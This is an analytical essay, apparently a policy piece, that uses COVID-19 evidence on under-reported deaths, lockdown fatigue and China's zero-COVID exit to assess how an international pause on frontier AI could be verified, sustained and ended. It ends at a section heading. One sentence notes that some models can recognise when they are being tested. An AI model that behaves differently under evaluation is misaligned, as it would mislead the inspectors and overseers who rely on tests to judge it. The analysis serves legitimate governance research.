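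Developers can also train their own model to imitate a rival model's answers, a method called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic supports stricter export controls, so it had an interest in publicising the case. Distillation still takes computing power and a capable model to start from, but it lets a company with fewer chips get more out of them.

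Followers can use distillation and published weights to catch up with the leaders, but not to get far beyond the best existing model. If every leading developer stopped, followers would have no newer model to copy and could pull ahead only through their own research and training. If only American companies stopped, Chinese developers could use existing American models to close the gap and then keep advancing on their own.

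## False reporting by governments and independent checks

Under an international pause, a government might conceal its own violations, just as smugglers conceal chips from governments. During the pandemic, several governments reported far fewer COVID-19 deaths than had occurred. Outsiders discovered this mainly by checking figures for deaths from all causes, which those governments had mostly not altered.

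### Excess mortality

An official COVID-19 toll counts only deaths that officials attribute to the virus. Excess mortality doesn't depend on that judgement, because it counts all deaths above the expected number. Suppose a country would normally have 100,000 deaths in a year, but 130,000 people die and the government attributes 6,000 of the deaths to COVID-19. Excess mortality is then 30,000, five times the official toll.

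Statisticians estimate the expected number of deaths from earlier years. In *Tracking excess mortality across countries during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Karlinsky and Kobak (2021) fitted a seasonal pattern and a yearly trend to each country's deaths from 2015 to 2019. Monthly deaths in Russia had been falling by about 2,300 each year, so a plain average of those years would have missed about 7,000 excess deaths a month in 2020.

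*The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues, 2022) puts worldwide excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 at 14.83 million (95% uncertainty interval 13.23 to 16.58 million). That is 2.74 times the 5.42 million COVID-19 deaths that governments had reported.

Much of that total comes from a statistical model. Only 100 countries had monthly national figures, including 6 of the 47 in the WHO's Africa region, and the team estimated the rest. India's estimated 4.74 million excess deaths are almost a third of the total, but the team had data from only 17 of its 36 states and territories. *Estimating excess mortality due to the COVID-19 pandemic*, a separate analysis, gives 4.07 million for India. Both analyses estimate 1.07 million for Russia, which published full data.

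### Undercounting without falsification

Karlinsky and Kobak also divided each country's excess deaths by its reported COVID-19 deaths. Some of their results are below. The end dates differ because some countries published their data much later than others.

| Country | Data until | Reported COVID-19 deaths | Excess deaths | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tajikistan | December 2020 | 90 | 9,000 | 100 |
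| Nicaragua | August 2020 | 140 | 7,000 | 51 |
| Belarus | June 2020 | 390 | 5,700 | 14 |
| Russia | April 2021 | 110,000 | 500,000 | 4.5 |
| United States | June 2021 | 590,000 | 640,000 | 1.1 |
| Peru, after revising its count | June 2021 | 190,000 | 190,000 | 1.0 |
| Germany | June 2021 | 90,000 | 39,000 | 0.4 |

A country can have a high ratio of excess deaths to reported COVID-19 deaths without its government falsifying the count. Peru at first counted only people who had tested positive, and it had too few tests. When the government widened its definition in 2021, the official toll rose from 69,342 to 180,764, and the ratio fell from 2.7 to 1.0. Excess deaths can also include people who died because hospitals were full.

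Social distancing can lower the ratio. It almost eliminated influenza for a time, so countries such as Germany had fewer deaths from other causes and a ratio below 1. A government could therefore hide some COVID-19 deaths and still appear honest by this measure. But Karlinsky and Kobak think ratios as large as those of Tajikistan, Nicaragua and Belarus strongly suggest deliberate under-reporting or misdiagnosis.

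### Telling falsification from weak records

In *Fighting the Disease or Manipulating the Data?* (2022), Knutsen and Kolvani tried to separate weak records from deliberate underreporting as causes of missing deaths across up to 175 countries. They reasoned that an accurate count requires officials able to register deaths and leaders willing to publish the result. They could not observe either directly, so they used state capacity as a proxy for ability and democracy as a proxy for willingness. If weak records explained all the missing deaths, democracies and autocracies with equal state capacity should have missed similar numbers.

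The study estimated how many deaths each country missed by subtracting the official toll from *The Economist*'s estimates of excess deaths up to September 2021. Countries that scored at least 0.5 on a democracy index from 0 to 1 reported an average of 116 COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 people and missed 51. Less democratic countries reported 39 and missed 152. Their official death rate was about a third of the democracies' rate, but with the missed deaths included it was slightly higher (191 against 167).

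When Knutsen and Kolvani controlled for state capacity, wealth, population and age, moving from the bottom of the democracy index to the top was still associated with about 150 fewer unreported deaths per 100,000 people. Moving from the least to the most impartial administration was associated with about 190 fewer. But a more capable administration improved reporting only in countries roughly as democratic as Iraq or Pakistan, or more so. In more autocratic countries it made no reliable difference, as one would expect if officials there could count the dead but their leaders didn't want the number published.

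This is good evidence about autocracies as a group, but it can't show that any particular government lied. *The Economist* also estimated deaths in countries without data using 121 indicators, including information about political regimes, so some of the link with democracy may come from the model itself. The result for state capacity is also less certain, because it was not statistically significant with another set of excess death figures.

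Neumayer and Plümper (2022), in *Does 'Data fudging' explain the autocratic advantage?*, also found a larger gap in autocracies after controlling for infection rates, vaccination and the strictness of restrictions, among other factors. They argue that every government wants to look successful, but autocrats have more control over health officials and less reason to fear that journalists will expose them.

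Falsified figures can also be suspiciously regular. *Anti-clustering in the national SARS-CoV-2 daily infection counts* (Roukema, 2020) compares countries' daily counts with the variation expected by chance. Independent random events averaging 100 a day typically vary by about 10, the square root of 100. Real counts should vary more, because infections come in clusters and offices report them in batches. In Algeria's smoothest 28 days, the variation was less than a third of what chance would produce. Russia, Belarus, Turkey and Tajikistan also had stretches that were too smooth, and smooth counts were more common where the press was less free.

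Weak record-keeping tends to make counts more erratic, so this test helps to distinguish it from manipulation. The test isn't conclusive, because an office that processes a fixed number of test results each day would also produce smooth figures. *Authoritarian Governments Appear to Manipulate COVID Data* (2020) used another common but weaker test, comparing the first digits of reported totals with Benford's law, under which numbers that grow over a wide range begin with 1 more often than with any other digit. Neumayer and Plümper object that the largest number usually has to be about 10,000 times the smallest for the law to apply, while Belarus never reported more than 11 deaths a day before 18 August 2021.

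The clearest evidence that governments hid deaths deliberately comes from individual countries. Russia's statistics agency attributed more than 81% of the rise in deaths to COVID-19, but the government left its official COVID-19 toll unchanged. A former employee of the agency described a regional official who "just draws a line by hand to flatten the curve". Belarus stopped publishing total deaths in June 2020. Hackers later obtained passport records, which implied about 14 times as many excess deaths as the official COVID-19 toll between March 2020 and March 2021.

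### Checks that did not need the government's help

The checks that worked measured something the government could not easily hide, and they did not need its cooperation. Total deaths came close to meeting both conditions. According to the Cato Institute (2023), officials enter each death in many independent registers, even in countries with weak institutions, so faking the national total would require many institutions to work together.

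But calculating excess mortality still required someone to publish total deaths. Turkey stopped doing so, and according to Karlinsky it had the numbers but did not want to explain the discrepancy. When he and Kobak asked China for monthly deaths, the reply was "we do not have the data you requested". Excess mortality was therefore least useful in some of the countries where outsiders most needed it, including China, whose cooperation an AI pause would require.

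Researchers studying Aden, Yemen, needed even less help from the authorities because they used satellite images to measure how fast the city's cemeteries were growing. They estimated 2,120 excess deaths between April and September 2020, when officials had reported 34 COVID-19 deaths. *Alternative epidemic indicators for COVID-19 in three settings* (McCabe, Whittaker and colleagues, 2023) compared this estimate with a survey that found antibodies in 27% of residents, and the two were consistent. In Addis Ababa, burial records largely matched the official toll, so checking burials can also support a government that reports honestly.

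The Aden estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 424 to 4,137. Its ratio of about 62 is higher than Nicaragua's, but war had left the city with little testing or registration, so even a very large gap doesn't prove that anyone lied.

Neumayer and Plümper suggest that many governments learned too late that researchers could use total deaths to expose false COVID-19 figures, and so did not falsify the totals. A government that signed an AI agreement would know from the start what inspectors planned to measure, and could plan how to evade them. Excess mortality also took months to calculate, and a developer could finish a forbidden training run in that time.

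### How much computing a violator would have to hide

The difficulty of verification, meaning the ways one party checks that another is keeping an agreement, depends partly on how small a violation can be. The time a training run takes is

time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved)

If sixteen H100s can each perform 10^15 FLOP per second but achieve half that speed in practice, together they perform 8 × 10^15 FLOP per second. At that rate, they reach 10^22 FLOP in 1.25 million seconds, or about two weeks, and 10^24 FLOP in about four years. The draft treaty's figures of a week and two years imply chips working twice as fast, which is possible because an H100 performs less precise arithmetic more quickly.

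A hidden cluster of this size would therefore exceed the draft's threshold for advance approval within weeks, but inspectors would have years to find it before it reached the level banned outright. More chips would shorten that time; ten such clusters working together with no loss of efficiency would reach 10^24 in about five months.

### Counting chips and finding data centres

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips rather than relying on finding secret data centres. Developers may be able to train one model across many smaller sites, which would be harder to find, but only a few companies make the chips. Inspectors could compare those companies' records with the chips each country declares, much as statisticians compared deaths from all causes with the official COVID-19 toll.

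Suppose records show that a country received a million H100s, but it declares only 940,000. Some chips will have failed, so inspectors also need an estimate of normal losses. If normal losses are 4%, 20,000 chips are unaccounted for. Running at half their peak speed, those chips could perform 10^24 FLOP in about 28 hours. A 2% error in the chip count could therefore conceal a serious violation, though it would hardly matter in a count of pandemic deaths.

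Inspectors can't learn from production records what a chip is doing. The records are also most trustworthy when the suspected country doesn't control the company that keeps them. Taiwan's TSMC could provide an independent count of many American-designed chips, but the Chinese government could pressure Chinese manufacturers to alter their records, so inspectors would need access to those factories too.

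Satellites can photograph a site without the government's permission. The images can show construction, cooling equipment and power lines, but not what the chips inside are doing. Electricity data can also help find large data centres, which are hard to power secretly. But both methods can miss a small cluster, because 16 H100s with their servers and cooling draw only roughly 23 kilowatts, about as much as ten electric kettles. The methods are therefore good for finding large sites and checking declarations, but they can't rule out small secret projects.

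Power readings taken inside a known data centre could in principle help distinguish training from answering customers' questions. Scher and Thiergart expect this to be difficult if a government is trying to deceive the inspectors. They think temporary access to the code would make it easier, because inspectors could then learn what each kind of work looks like.

### Inspectors and monitoring on the chip

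Inspectors could start without new technology by visiting declared data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none are removed. Scher and Thiergart argue that such access can often substitute for technical tools that don't yet exist.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes that the United States and China each place inspectors inside the other's frontier AI companies. The inspectors could read code, internal messages and records of how the chips were used. Many companies already collect this information, and some record employees' screens and keystrokes. Inspectors could also question staff and use AI to search the files for possible violations.

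One objection is that inspectors would learn trade secrets. AI Frontiers replies that states can already steal most of them by hacking or recruiting employees. Even if that is true, a government could still refuse to hand over secrets that a rival would otherwise have to steal. The proposal also depends on finding every important project, because inspectors at a declared company would not see a secret project elsewhere.

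Inspections require cooperation, which Turkey and Belarus withdrew once their figures became embarrassing. An AI treaty would at least give refusal consequences, since turning inspectors away would immediately alert the other side. Turkey broke no such agreement when it withheld its death totals. But states may hesitate to demand inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, which has no right to refuse, yet no member has ever done so.

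Monitoring on the chip could reduce the need for visits. To check a chip's location, several servers around the world would each send it a message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of that server, because the signal has to travel there and back. A slow reply proves little, because networks also cause delays. The method also depends on a secret digital key inside the chip, and anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

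Location doesn't show what a chip is doing either. Scher and Thiergart discuss a tamper-resistant processor that could save samples of an AI chip's memory or control which other chips it works with. In November 2024, they thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. But Scher still says in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) that methods for checking how chips are used need significant development.

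A simpler method limits the connections between chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to each other but only a slow link to the outside. They could still send text to customers, but they could not efficiently exchange data with other groups of chips to train a model together, which requires sending much more data. Scher and Thiergart consider this especially promising because it needs only minor changes to existing technology and no access to code. But it does need inspectors to check that nobody adds a connection.

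Data centres could also keep records of all their computing, and inspectors could rerun a sample of the work to check the records. The records would have to be nearly complete. Ten thousand H100s provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors couldn't account for 1% of that time, those hours could supply about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, 13 times the draft treaty's threshold for advance approval. Rerunning the work also requires a data centre that both governments trust not to leak secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

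### Whistleblowers

Someone inside a secret project can reveal details that are missing from satellite images and sales records, including who ordered the work and what it is for. Scher thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence gathering would probably be the most effective ways to find covert projects. He suggests anonymous channels, payment and guaranteed asylum for whistleblowers and their families. One model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which offers informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

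During the pandemic, an insider described how Russian officials altered their figures, but Chinese authorities detained health workers who tried to warn others about the virus. Fear of punishment could similarly silence researchers in a secret state AI project, so a lack of tips is weak evidence that a government is complying. Tips may also be mistaken or malicious, so inspectors would need the right to investigate them.

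### Why research is harder to check than training

A researcher can test many new ideas on far fewer chips than a frontier training run needs. Scher cites an analysis which found that developers had made about half of the algorithmic advances behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less than the equivalent of eight H100s, or around 10^21 FLOP. Eight H100s at half speed would perform that much computation in about three days. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

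Small experiments could help a violator get around a compute limit, but many ideas that work on a small model fail on a large one, and some of the most important advances help large models much more than small ones. Researchers who want to advance frontier AI would therefore probably need more chips eventually, which would make them easier to detect.

A ban would also discourage people who would be hard to catch. Scher informally estimates that criminalising frontier research would reduce the total effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. Companies would probably stop openly funding the work, and many researchers would not risk prison. A government that ordered its own scientists to continue could protect them from prosecution, so the estimate applies more to private violators than to a secret state project.

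Scher lists 28 possible measures. At companies that have declared their work, software could review all code and flag possible violations without showing the rest to human inspectors. Full-time auditors could also work on site, as inspectors have done at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. These measures could reveal a lot about a known company, but Scher warns that governments could misuse them for surveillance or to suppress legitimate research.

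Inspectors could also look for the results of secret research. Someone who invents a better training method in a small hidden laboratory may want to use it on a large cluster. If inspectors review the methods used in every large training run, they could notice one that no permitted project had developed. These reviews could keep the method out of the largest known data centres, but they wouldn't prevent its invention or stop a violator from using it on hidden chips.

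Inspectors could also test whether models are improving faster than the permitted computing power and research would explain. This is the closest AI equivalent to measuring excess mortality, because inspectors would look for a gap between expected and observed results. But demographers can predict a country's normal deaths within a few per cent, and nobody can yet reliably predict a model's abilities from the resources used to build it. An unexplained improvement would therefore justify an investigation but wouldn't prove cheating. Inspectors could also miss an improvement, because some models can recognise when they are being tested and a government could refuse to submit its best one.

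Checks on researchers may become less useful as AI takes over their work. So few people can currently advance the frontier that inspectors could interview many of them and watch for those who disappear into secret projects. If AI models can do the research themselves, a violator will need only a capable model and enough hidden chips. Scher therefore considers secret data centres the hardest problem, and thinks it would get worse if governments reached an agreement only after AI had learned to do most research.

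## How long restrictions held and how they ended

Most lockdowns lasted weeks or months, but an AI pause might have to last years. Some COVID restrictions weakened slowly as people stopped following them, and others ended suddenly when a government gave up enforcing them.

### Did people tire of the rules?

In March 2020, some people in Britain wanted to delay restrictions because they expected the public to tire of them quickly. In an open letter that month, 681 behavioural scientists doubted that enough was known about "behavioural fatigue" to justify waiting.

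Researchers later tested the idea with 238,797 survey responses from 14 countries and phone records from 124 countries, covering March to December 2020. They compared each later month with the first 30 days after a country's first compulsory restriction, and adjusted for changes in how strict the rules were.

| Behaviour | Change after five to six months |
|---|---|
| Avoiding gatherings (five-point scale) | −0.68 |
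| Avoiding going out (five-point scale) | −0.54 |
| Time spent at home | −6.8 percentage points |
| Visits to shops and leisure venues | +19.3 percentage points |
| Wearing a mask (five-point scale) | +0.73 |

People therefore kept their distance less but wore masks more. Distancing fell by 15% in the surveys, while in the phone records people lost 44% of the extra time at home they had added in the first month. Late in the year they became slightly more careful again, reversing 15% to 19% of the decline. Distancing fell in every region and social group, but less in countries where people trusted each other.

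These figures can't show that tiredness caused the decline in distancing. If people had gone out mainly because they needed money, distancing should have fallen most in poor countries, but it fell most in rich ones. Most of the decline also remained after the researchers controlled for trends in deaths and for web searches about the virus, which are rough measures of fear. But they had no good data on whether police had become more lenient.

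In *Pandemic fatigue*, Reicher and Drury (2021) reject the idea that people grew tired of complying. They cite British surveys in which at least 90% of people still followed the rules on hygiene, distancing and masks most of the time. Only about 18% followed the rules on self-isolation, which they attribute to a lack of money and practical help. In the first lockdown, the poorest people were six times more likely than the richest to leave home, but just as motivated to stay in. The BMJ's earlier article *The concept of "fatigue" in tackling covid-19* (2020) notes that self-isolation had been low throughout the pandemic, so growing fatigue could not explain it.

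Both sides can be right about behaviour, because someone who follows the rules "most of the time" in both April and September may still go out more in September. *Development and validation of the pandemic fatigue scale* (Lilleholt, Zettler and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence on fatigue itself. It surveyed people in Denmark and Germany about how tired they were of the precautions and of news about the virus. Fatigue rose from October 2020 to March 2021 but had fallen by September 2021, so it did not simply build up until people gave in. People who felt more of it reported taking fewer precautions, and in an experiment with 1,584 people, lowering their motivation also lowered their intention to comply.

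Fatigue with restrictions would matter less in an AI pause, because far fewer people would have to obey it. Companies don't suffer from isolation as people did in lockdowns, and they can pay staff to handle compliance. Audits and reports might even become routine, as wearing masks did. But giving up a valuable training run would remain costly, and the voters and officials who pay for inspections could lose interest if nothing went wrong.

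### How China enforced zero-COVID

From 23 January 2020 to 6 December 2022, China's government tried to stop every outbreak completely. It tested whole cities, sometimes many times. *Hope and trust*, a study of videos posted by Guangzhou residents, describes one resident who filmed her seventh test. According to the study, officials used the results to grade areas by risk and to decide when to lift a lockdown.

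Each person also had a "health code" on their phone, based on test results and visits to risky areas. *Seeing Like a State, Enacting Like an Algorithm* describes how staff blocked most entrances to gated housing compounds and checked codes at the rest. This was much harder in older districts, where buildings stood on open streets.

In China, neighbourhood workers visited homes and enforced quarantine in person. They managed small "grids" into which local governments had been dividing cities since 2004, with around 600 households in each grid in middle-class areas (Habich-Sobiegalla and Plümmer, 2022, *Topologies of power in China's grid-style social management during the COVID-19 pandemic*). China could act quickly in 2020 because these workers were already in place on almost every street.

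### Omicron and the cost of enforcement

China's COVID-19 policy controlled the earlier variants well enough for the economy to recover in late 2020 and 2021. Omicron was much more contagious and spread faster than the system could contain it, so achieving the same aim took far more work. Local governments responded with more lockdowns and mass testing, as The Diplomat's *Decoding China's COVID-19 Policy U-Turn* (2023) recounts.

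It also took far more money. Reuters' *Chinese provinces spent at least $51.6 billion on COVID curbs in 2022* (2023) totals the spending of the 20 or so provinces that had published figures. Guangdong, the largest provincial economy, spent 71 billion yuan in 2022, more than double its 2020 spending. Its three-year total of 147 billion yuan was larger than the initial investment in China's national chip fund, which CNN (2023) puts at 138.7 billion yuan.

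At the same time, a housing slump was cutting local governments' income. According to Stanford APARC's *When the Storm Hit*, the two together pushed hidden local debt to new highs. An analysis in China Leadership Monitor identifies the state of public finances, especially local ones, as the most likely decisive reason for ending the policy.

### The protests and the December exit

China's government eased the rules slightly on 11 November 2022. But local officials were unsure how to loosen them and imposed harsher restrictions instead, according to Chatham House's *China's zero-COVID cannot continue, reopening is needed* (2022). Later that month, a fire killed ten people in an apartment building in Urumqi, Xinjiang. The Wire China's *What China's Zero-COVID Drama Foreshadows* (2022) reports that locked doors and blocked entrances had stopped them from escaping.

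The fire set off China's largest anti-government protests since 1989. On 27 and 28 November tens of thousands of people demonstrated in major cities and on about 75 university campuses, according to Asia Times' *How China fell into its zero-Covid trap* (2022).

On 7 December 2022, China's central government issued ten new guidelines. The Diplomat (2023) argues that the government meant to return to the more targeted controls of 2020 and 2021, but in practice most restrictions ended. About nine in ten people caught the virus within weeks.

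It is hard to say how much the protests mattered. The government never credited them, but a former editor of a Communist Party newspaper told the South China Morning Post that they had sped up the decision (*How political and economic pressure led to Beijing's abrupt U-turn on zero-Covid*). Omicron was already spreading widely and local governments were short of money, so the policy might have collapsed soon anyway.

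### Strong enforcement without a planned exit

China officially reported about 81,000 hospital deaths from COVID-19 between 9 December and 30 January. *Excess mortality in Mainland China after the end of the Zero COVID policy* (Fung, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reviews four national estimates of excess deaths that winter, ranging from 0.71 to 1.87 million. All four are uncertain because, without national death records, they had to rely on a household survey, obituaries or web searches about funerals. But registers from one Shanghai town show 317 deaths in two months, when about 125 would have been normal.

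The policy may still have saved lives overall. The lowest of the four estimates of later deaths comes from *Inferring China's excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic*, which also estimates that the policy saved 1.48 million lives before December 2022. Subtracting the later deaths leaves a net gain of 767,000 lives, but there is no net gain if the highest of the four estimates is right.

Many of the deaths were foreseeable. In May 2022, researchers forecast about 1.6 million deaths if the government lifted the policy while Omicron was spreading, and suggested how to reopen in stages. China had fully vaccinated a billion people by September 2021, but its own vaccines worked less well against Omicron, and the government did not authorise foreign mRNA vaccines for its citizens. New Zealand and Australia, by contrast, reopened once most adults were vaccinated.

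China's experience suggests that strict enforcement can last for years and then fail within weeks, and that the time it gains is useful only if people use it to prepare. In an AI pause, that would mean doing safety research and building defences against misuse. A sudden end could be especially dangerous because companies might have kept buying chips. If their computing power doubled every six months, they would have 64 times as much after a three-year pause and could train a far more capable model almost at once.

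### Better algorithms under a fixed limit

Omicron made China's rules less effective even though the rules hadn't changed, and better algorithms would do the same to a fixed compute limit. If algorithms kept improving at the rate Scher and colleagues estimate, regulators would have to cut a limit of 10^24 FLOP to about 3.3 × 10^23 after one year and 3.7 × 10^22 after three to hold capabilities constant. By then, a forbidden model that once required 12,000 H100s for a hundred days would need only about 440 for the same period, and they would draw roughly 0.6 megawatts instead of 17. Inspectors would have to find smaller and smaller sites, much as Chinese officials had to detect infections earlier and earlier.

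Progress would probably be slower than this under a pause, because the estimate comes from years when companies researched openly and had plenty of chips for experiments. Governments can also restrict research into algorithms directly, which they could not do with the virus's mutations.

### Gan's model of a pause between rivals

Cheating would also become easier as chips accumulated. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), by the economist Li Gan, models how this could eventually undermine an agreement between two countries.

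In the main example, the leading country is six months ahead. The follower advances through its own research and by copying the leader, and copying closes about 10.6% of the remaining gap each month. Copying helps less as the gap narrows, so the follower would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped.

Both countries then agree to pause for 36 months. They stop improving their models but continue safety research, and their computing power keeps doubling every six months. Gan assumes that research speeds up with the square root of computing power, so a secret project that starts two years into the pause can do its own research four times as fast as one that starts on the first day. It would catch up in 5.7 months instead of 12, even though the visible gap between the countries has not changed. The other country would have only those 5.7 months to discover the project and respond.

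Gan then asks when both countries would choose to join the agreement and obey it. He gives each outcome a value:

| Outcome for one country | Value |
|---|---|
| It cheats and the rival does not respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It keeps waiting while the rival cheats | 0.6 |

If monitoring would uncover a secret project at an average rate of m times a month, and the other country has w months to respond, the chance that the cheat escapes detection in time is e^(−m × w). A cheat who is caught ends up in a race, worth 1.0. Cheating therefore doesn't pay if

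3.2 × e^(−m × w) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−m × w)) ≤ 2.5

which requires m × w to be at least 0.383. Monitoring also costs each country 27 × m. Pausing is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither will pay for an m above 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.0556. Both conditions can hold only if w is at least 0.383 ÷ 0.0556, which is 6.89 months.

| Months into the pause | Months to respond | Monitoring needed (m) | Would both cooperate? |
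|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | No |

The time to respond falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than the agreement is worth to either country. China's local governments faced a similar problem when Omicron raised the cost of enforcement.

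Even while the agreement holds, this level of monitoring would have only a 32% chance of catching a secret project in time. That is enough to make cheating not worth the risk, but it would not reassure anyone who thinks a single violation could be catastrophic. By Gan's formula, reducing a cheat's chance of success to 10% at the start would cost each country about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the pause.

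### How much depends on the chosen numbers

Gan says that no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and to control over AI, and he does not present month 18.9 as a forecast. Changing one assumption at a time can move the date a long way:

| Change | Last month in which both would cooperate |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
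| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader, and copies nothing | Never |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader would win 60% of control in a race, not half | 2.9 |

The example also assumes that being overtaken, even temporarily, is a decisive loss. Under Gan's numbers, a leader that waited out the full pause would fall behind for a while but still be first to build AI that surpasses the best human experts. A government that cared only about finishing first would therefore have less to fear from a rival's breach and less reason to breach the pause itself.

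Racing may also be too dangerous for a threat to race to be credible. The values above are based on a 40% chance of catastrophe if both countries race, but the rest of the model is based on a scenario in which that chance is 80%. At 80%, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than restart, so it could not deter cheating. Cooperation would be possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4, after safety research had made a race less dangerous.

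The general result is more reliable than any of these dates. If chips keep accumulating, a secret project can catch up sooner, so an agreement needs better or cheaper monitoring over time. Gan assumes that computing power quadruples every year, but Epoch AI finds that chip sales grow about 2.5 times a year, and slower growth would give countries longer to respond. Limiting chip production would give them even more time, because growth in computing power is the only thing that shortens that time in the model. But the model leaves out better algorithms discovered during the pause, which would also shorten it.

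### Rules for ending a pause

Governments could avoid an exit like China's by deciding in advance how a pause would end. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examined nuclear, naval, biological and environmental treaties and found none with conditions for ending once it had achieved its purpose. Most of their exit rules cover countries that want to leave early.

A fixed end date for a pause is easy to check, but it doesn't depend on whether AI has become safer, and companies could spend the final months preparing to race. Governments could instead end the pause after a period without AI accidents. That would be weak evidence of safety, because the models allowed during the pause might be safe when stronger ones were not. Someone who wanted the pause to continue could also cause an accident deliberately. A council of experts could judge the danger more accurately,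 but governments may not want to give it the power to end the pause.

Finke recommends a first term of five years for the pause, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the compute limit. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the countries could not agree on them, they could extend the pause by two years or end it. Finke prefers to raise the limit gradually, which would also reduce the danger of a sudden rush to use stored-up computing power.

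A country could leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances if it gave four months' notice. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken about that long, so members could respond if a country outside the agreement began to catch up.

This plan postpones the hardest decision, which is what would make it safe to resume training. A government that wanted to resume could reject every proposed condition and then refuse an extension, and the pause would end with no agreement on what was safe. Five years is also more than three times as long as cooperation lasts in Gan's main example. For cooperation to last that long, monitoring would have to become much cheaper or chip growth much slower.

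### Could a temporary pause become permanent?

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett worries instead that a pause could last too long. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), he estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would delay advanced AI by more than ten years through restrictions with no fixed end. His example is Germany's moratorium on nuclear power after the 2011 Fukushima accident, which was meant to last three months but became part of a complete phase-out.

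Barnett expects an AI pause to be extended by default because nobody knows how to prove that a new model is safe. He also expects restarting to become more frightening each year as chips accumulate. He argues that as training became cheaper, governments could maintain a long ban only with worldwide surveillance, and that people would meanwhile go without the wealth and medical advances that AI might bring.

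Most pandemic restrictions ended. Britain's Coronavirus Act had a two-year limit, and most of its temporary powers expired in March 2022. Lockdowns and vaccine checks disappeared from nearly every country, including China, whose government had more power than most to keep them.

Governments kept some emergency powers longer or used them for new purposes. The US government used a public health order to expel migrants at its borders from March 2020 until May 2023, long after most Americans had returned to normal life. In 2022, when its pandemic powers were about to expire, Hungary's government declared a new emergency over the war in Ukraine. In June 2022, officials in the Chinese city of Zhengzhou turned bank customers' health codes red to stop them from protesting about their frozen savings.

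Lockdowns ended partly because almost everyone wanted their old lives back. Few voters would feel an AI pause as strongly, since they could keep using existing models and would not know which inventions they were missing. That supports Barnett's worry that a pause could become permanent. But AI companies and their investors would lobby hard to end it, and each government would fear that its rival was about to leave. A pause between the United States and China therefore seems more likely to end too early than to last forever. A ban is more likely to become permanent in a country with no frontier companies, where it would cost little and few people would campaign against it.

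An expiry date like the one in Britain's law would make a pause less likely to become permanent, because legislators would have to vote to continue it. Companies would also know when to have their chips ready.

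## Whether states obeyed international rules

A pause agreed between the United States and China would depend on two governments that nobody can arrest or fine. Before 2020, nearly every government had accepted an agreement with the same limitation, the International Health Regulations (IHR). The IHR set rules for reporting outbreaks and limited the restrictions countries could place on each other's travellers and goods.

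### What the Regulations required

The 196 countries in the International Health Regulations (IHR) promised to report any event that might become an international health emergency. A government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours if its officials judge that an event meets at least two of four criteria: it is serious, it is unusual, it could spread abroad, or it could lead other countries to restrict travel or trade. The WHO can also ask a government about rumours and press reports, and the government then has 24 hours to give a first reply.

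Article 43 covers restrictions on travel and trade. The WHO's recommendations are only advice, and a government may go beyond them if it has scientific grounds and no milder measure would protect people as well. A government that turns travellers away, or delays them for more than 24 hours, must tell the WHO within 48 hours and explain its health reasons.

The WHO can ask a government to reconsider a restriction, but it can't impose a penalty, and it needs the government's consent to send investigators. Countries can take a dispute to arbitration only if both sides agree.

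### Closed borders and missing explanations

On 30 January 2020, the WHO declared an international emergency and advised against restrictions on travel or trade. The next day, the United States announced that it would bar most foreigners who had recently been in China. By 27 February, 38 countries had told the WHO about measures that significantly interfered with international traffic.

Habibi and colleagues wrote in *The Lancet* that February that at least two-thirds of the countries with such measures had not reported them to the WHO. By the end of March, more than nine in ten people lived in a country that restricted arrivals from abroad, according to the Pew Research Center. The World Tourism Organization, a UN agency, found that all 217 destinations it tracked had restrictions by 20 April. By contrast, at most about a quarter of countries imposed such measures during the 2009 influenza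 pandemic and the West African Ebola epidemic, Lee, Worsnop and colleagues wrote in *The Lancet* in 2020.

States that closed their borders did not necessarily breach the International Health Regulations. Habibi and colleagues argued that many early restrictions were illegal because they lacked scientific support, but Article 43 of the regulations does allow stricter measures than the WHO recommends. The experience of New Zealand and Australia later suggested that closed borders could work, so the WHO's advice may have been wrong for some countries.

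The duty to explain is a better test of obedience because complying took so little effort. A government could keep its border closed and comply by sending a letter, yet most didn't in the first weeks. Overworked health ministries may have forgotten, but they also had little reason to comply, since countries that stayed silent faced no consequences. An AI agreement that relied on governments to declare their own data centres would probably have the same problem unless somebody checked the declarations and acted on omissions.

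### Why reporting an outbreak was unattractive

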